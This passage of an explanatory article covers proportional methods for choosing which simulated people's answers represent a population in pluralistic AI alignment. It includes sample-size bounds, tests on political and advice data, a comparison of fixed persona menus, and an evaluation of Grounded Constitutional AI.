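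The proof is the same budget argument as for SEAR. It doesn't use the triangle inequality, so the rewards can take any form. But a reward of 0.8 has to mean the same thing for everyone. If the rewards are dot products of unit vectors, a higher reward always means a shorter distance, so REAR and SEAR make the same selection.

For m candidate answers, REAR takes time proportional to mn log n, mostly to sort the n people by reward for each answer. The program then records how far down each list it must go to find n/k of unspent budget. Budgets only shrink, so these positions only move forward, by at most n steps each. Each payment may require an update to all m lists, but there are at most n + k payments, because everyone who pays in a round, except possibly the last person, uses up their budget. The work after sorting therefore takes about mn steps. In July 2026, Aziz and colleagues lowered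 their bound for SEAR to a multiple of n²(log n + k), which is almost as good when k is small.

Running k-means with clusters of equal size can fail to give a proportional selection, even though each cluster contains exactly one quota. Kraiczy and colleagues show this with an example of nine people and three places. Three people are at the centre of a circle, and two are at each of three evenly spaced points on its edge. The total squared loss is lowest when each pair on the edge shares a cluster with one person from the centre. The person nearest to each cluster's average is then on the edge, so nobody at the centre is selected. The three people at the centre make up a full quota, and they could block this selection in the core for every α.

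### Why a sample is enough

A provider can't simulate everyone in a large country. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample is enough if rewards are dot products of unit vectors and each sampled person's simulation gives that person's ideal answer. For a population of H people, the required sample size is

n = ln(2kH/δ) / (2ε²),

where δ is the accepted probability of failure and ε is a margin on the size of a group. With k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the formula gives about 16,000 people for a world of eight billion and about 14,200 for a country of 340 million. (The paper puts the first figure at roughly 9,000, which matches ε = 0.04.) Doubling the population adds only 385 people to the sample. The margin means that a group needs 13% of the population to claim one answer, instead of 10%, and 23% to claim two.

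The sample size grows slowly because the proof covers few groups. The population has 2ᴴ possible groups, but the proof covers only kH of them, one for each person and each ℓ. Each group consists of the people nearest to that person, enough to make up ℓ quotas plus the margin. The probability that the sample contains too few members of a given group is at most 2e^(−2nε²), and the formula keeps the sum of these probabilities below δ.

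The guarantee for all other groups is weaker. Suppose every member of a large group is within an angle β of c, the ideal answer of somebody in the population. Then the people nearest to c are also within β of c, and the sample contains at least ℓ quotas of them.

- If at least ℓ of these sampled people were selected, their answers are within 2β of every member of the group.
- Otherwise, at least one of them, a, was not selected. The others are all within 2β of a, so reward PJR+ for the sample guarantees ℓ selected answers that are each within 2β of one of them. Going by way of that person and c, each of these answers is within 2β + β + β = 4β of every member of the group.

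The sample guarantees 0.84 if c would give every member a reward of 0.99, but only 0.30 if c would give them 0.95.

Kraiczy and colleagues also give a sample size that depends on the number of dimensions, not on k or the size of the population. A sample of this size limits the loss to three times the distance to the rival answer, but the rivals can come only from the sample.

### Selecting people before asking them

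REAR needs an answer from every simulated person before it can choose ten, so with 1,000 people it discards 990 answers. A provider that knows each person's preference vector for the prompt can avoid this, because the vector is also the position of the person's ideal answer. The provider can run SEAR on the vectors and then query only the ten selected simulations. If every simulation gives its person's ideal answer, the selection is the same as it would be after querying all 1,000.

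Real simulations make errors. Let α be the largest angle between any person's vector and their simulation's answer. If some rival answer is within β of every member of a group, selecting first guarantees that at least one member has an answer within α + β + min(α, β).

The provider may not know the vectors either, for example if it rents simulations that return only text. In that case, it can train a small model to predict where each simulation's answer would lie in the embedding. If every prediction is within an angle η of the actual answer, the guarantee becomes β + 2α + 4η. The table shows what this means when the rival gives every member a reward of 0.99, α is 10° and η is 5°:

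| Method | Simulations queried | Reward guaranteed to some member |
|---|---|---|
| Select by known preference vectors, then query | 10 | 0.90 |
| Query everyone, then select by their answers | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| Select by predicted answers, then query | 10 | 0.67 |

Prediction avoids 99% of the expensive calls, but it weakens the guarantee considerably even when the errors are small. Both α and η are maximums over the whole pool, so one badly simulated person out of 1,000 can make the guarantee useless. A provider can measure η by querying every simulation in advance, but measuring α requires knowing what the real people prefer.

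*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) treats every possible statement as a candidate, rather than only answers from particular people, and uses a language model to search for a short list of statements that represents a population proportionally. According to Kraiczy and colleagues, this takes too many language model calls for a system that has to answer users quickly.

### Tests on political questions and personal advice

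Kraiczy and colleagues tested selection by predicted answers in two settings. In the first, they simulated 310 participants from a session on the discussion platform Remesh about the 2024 US campus protests. The participants were demographically representative of the United States but had answered only four questions, so a language model wrote 1,000 more on related topics such as free speech and military aid. Each simulation was a small Llama model that received one participant's demographic profile, written opinions and votes.

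The second setting was a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The data cover 992 posts and 4,567 users. The simulator was HumanLM, a model trained to respond as particular users would. Auditing mPJR+ is slow, so the evaluation used a sample of 300 users.

Both settings used the embedding that Blair and colleagues had tuned to follow preferences more closely than wording. The test compared choosing simulations with SEAR, with k-means and at random. SEAR and k-means both used the predicted answers. In both settings, and for every k from 3 to 10, the simulations chosen by SEAR satisfied mPJR+ on the largest share of prompts.

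All three methods satisfied mPJR+ less often as k increased. SEAR always satisfies it when given every answer, so its failures come from prediction errors. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect that these errors matter more at larger k because smaller groups are then entitled to representation.

The paper also works through six illustrative prompts with k = 4. SEAR satisfied mPJR+ on five of them, random choice on three and k-means on two. The prompts were chosen partly because their answers are easy to plot in two dimensions, so these results aren't a fair estimate of the success rates.

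One question was whether students should be allowed to set up protest camps on university property. K-means chose four answers opposing the camps, while SEAR chose two opposing them and two allowing them under certain conditions. SEAR's selection was similar when it had access to all the answers.

Another of the six prompts gives reason to doubt the measure itself. It asks whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, and about 80% of the simulated people said yes. With four places, the quota is 25%, so those who said no were too few to claim one. SEAR chose four answers in favour, all with much the same proviso about the fund's finances. K-means chose three in favour and one against, but this selection violated mPJR+ because the dense cluster of people in favour had too few answers close to them.

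A response based on SEAR's four answers would not show the user that a fifth of these people disagree, even though SAGE is meant to show people the range of opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes Overton pluralism, which presents a range of views that people hold without necessarily matching how common each one is, from distributional pluralism, which reproduces the frequency of each answer. In this example, the k-means selection seems better by both standards. A larger k would help, because with ten places the people who said no would make up about two quotas.

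### Representing the simulations or the people

In all these tests, Kraiczy and colleagues measured how well the selection represented the simulated people. They had no data on how real people would rate the answers, so they treated each simulation's answer as its person's true preference, which amounts to setting α to zero.

On Reddit, this assumption is clearly wrong. When a real commenter blamed the poster, HumanLM gave the opposite verdict 87% of the time. Suppose 30% of real commenters blame a poster. If the same error rate applies and there are no errors in the other direction, only about 4% of the simulated commenters will blame the poster. With ten places, the real critics would deserve three answers, but the simulated critics would be too few to deserve even one, so a selection without any critics could pass the audit.

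The errors on Remesh are unknown because the participants never answered the 1,000 new questions. Researchers could test this directly by asking the simulations and the people they imitate the same new questions, then auditing the selection against the people's answers. Kraiczy and colleagues also ask how the method should handle simulations that are less accurate for some groups than for others. Uneven accuracy would be especially harmful here because it could shrink a group below the quota before selection begins.

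### A fixed menu or a new selection for each prompt

Modular pluralism, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses several "community" models to answer each prompt, and the set is the same every time. Kraiczy and colleagues object that a fixed set can't reflect the full variety of questions people ask.

A small example shows how a fixed menu can fail even if the provider chooses it as well as possible. Four groups of 25 people each answer three questions, and there are two places, so the quota is 50:

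| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Group D | No | No | Yes |

Every question divides the population in half, so each side deserves one of the two places. But any two groups agree on exactly one question. If the provider always consults A and B, for example, both say yes to question 1, and the 50 people who would say no are unrepresented. Every other pair also fails on one question. A provider that can choose a new pair for each question can always represent both sides.

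A fixed menu still has advantages. The provider can test a handful of models thoroughly, whereas selecting per prompt may use any of 1,000 simulations. Users can learn what to expect from each option and choose one themselves. Selecting per prompt suits a system that combines several views in one response, but a user who wants a consistent tone from day to day needs a stable persona.

The personality presets in ChatGPT are a fixed menu of this kind. OpenAI's help page describes what each preset is good for and compares their responses to the same request. When asked how to spend a rainy day indoors, the Efficient preset lists activities, while the Cynical one jokes about having an excuse to avoid chores. These descriptions help users choose a preset, but they don't show whether a large group would prefer a persona that isn't on the menu. To audit the menu, OpenAI would also need users' ratings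 of some presets it rejected.

Clustering descriptions of personas is a poor substitute for such ratings. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes a method for building a small group of simulated people whose combined answers match human survey results. In one test, k-means clustering of text embeddings reduced 1,000 personas to 300, and a regression then chose among those by their survey answers. This worked no better than skipping the clustering. The paper attributes the result to the embeddings' tendency to group personas by wording and style, which need not match differences in their answers.

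Rachel Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses simulated people as judges instead. For each prompt, a jury of personalised reward models chooses among several candidate responses. The paper suggests that the jury could satisfy justified representation, so that every large enough group is represented. In the trial, however, jurors were drawn at random, with equal numbers from each time period.

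### Principles from people's own statements

Proportional clustering can also help decide which principles a model should follow. In constitutional alignment, a developer trains a model to follow a constitution, which is a list of principles written in ordinary language. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) construct such a list from what people say they want. Brandon Fain co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the core for clustering.

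Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), draws half of its principles from the reasons people gave for preferring one response to another. The other half come from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words how AI should behave. Only the PRISM half uses proportional clustering:

1. A language model splits each person's statement into separate principles. A request to be friendly and to remember past conversations, for example, becomes two.
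2. An embedding model turns each principle into a vector.
3. Proportionally fair clustering groups the vectors. The number of clusters is limited so that each should represent at least three principles.
4. The principle closest to the average of each cluster becomes its representative, and the method merges clusters that are nearly identical.
5. A language model summarises the five most central principles in each cluster as one.
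6. The method ranks the clusters by the average squared distance within them, removes remaining duplicates, and keeps the five tightest.

Bell and colleagues don't use proportional clustering for the reasons, because people's complaints depend heavily on which prompts they happened to see. For instance, people have little cause to mention offensive language if the model already avoids it.

The proportional guarantee covers less than it may appear to. The clustering groups principles rather than people, so someone who lists six principles counts six times as much as someone who lists one. It also uses a general-purpose embedding. Bell and colleagues consider the exact choice of embedding unimportant, but Blair and colleagues found that general-purpose embeddings often place opposite opinions close together if the wording is similar.

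The final ranking is a bigger problem, because it ignores how many principles each cluster contains. With 300 principles, there can be up to 100 clusters. Five clusters of three almost identical principles could fill all five places with only 15 of the 300 principles between them. If the clustering had chosen five centres directly, a group would have needed 60 principles to be entitled to one.

To evaluate the result, Bell and colleagues compared a ten-principle GCAI constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), an earlier method that infers principles from people's choices alone. Of the 101 survey participants, 51 compared the two complete lists:

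| Question | Preferred GCAI | Preferred ICAI | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The other 50 participants rated individual principles without seeing the full lists. They rated the two methods' principles similarly on most qualities, but rated ICAI's higher on fairness (4.33 out of 5, compared with 4.08). Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution partly by how its principles fit together.

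The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the GCAI model's responses and 37% of the ICAI model's. The two models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

None of this isolates the effect of proportional clustering, because GCAI also uses people's reasons, adds the PRISM statements, and summarises and ranks principles differently from ICAI. The PRISM data alone could explain much of the preference for GCAI's constitution. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but 0.7% of the reasons, and all 70 survey comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. ICAI had no access to the PRISM statements, so it had little chance of producing principles on these subjects.

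A fairer test would run k-means and proportional clustering on the same PRISM principles, with every other step unchanged. The people who wrote the original statements could then say which list represents them better. Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before a developer uses them.
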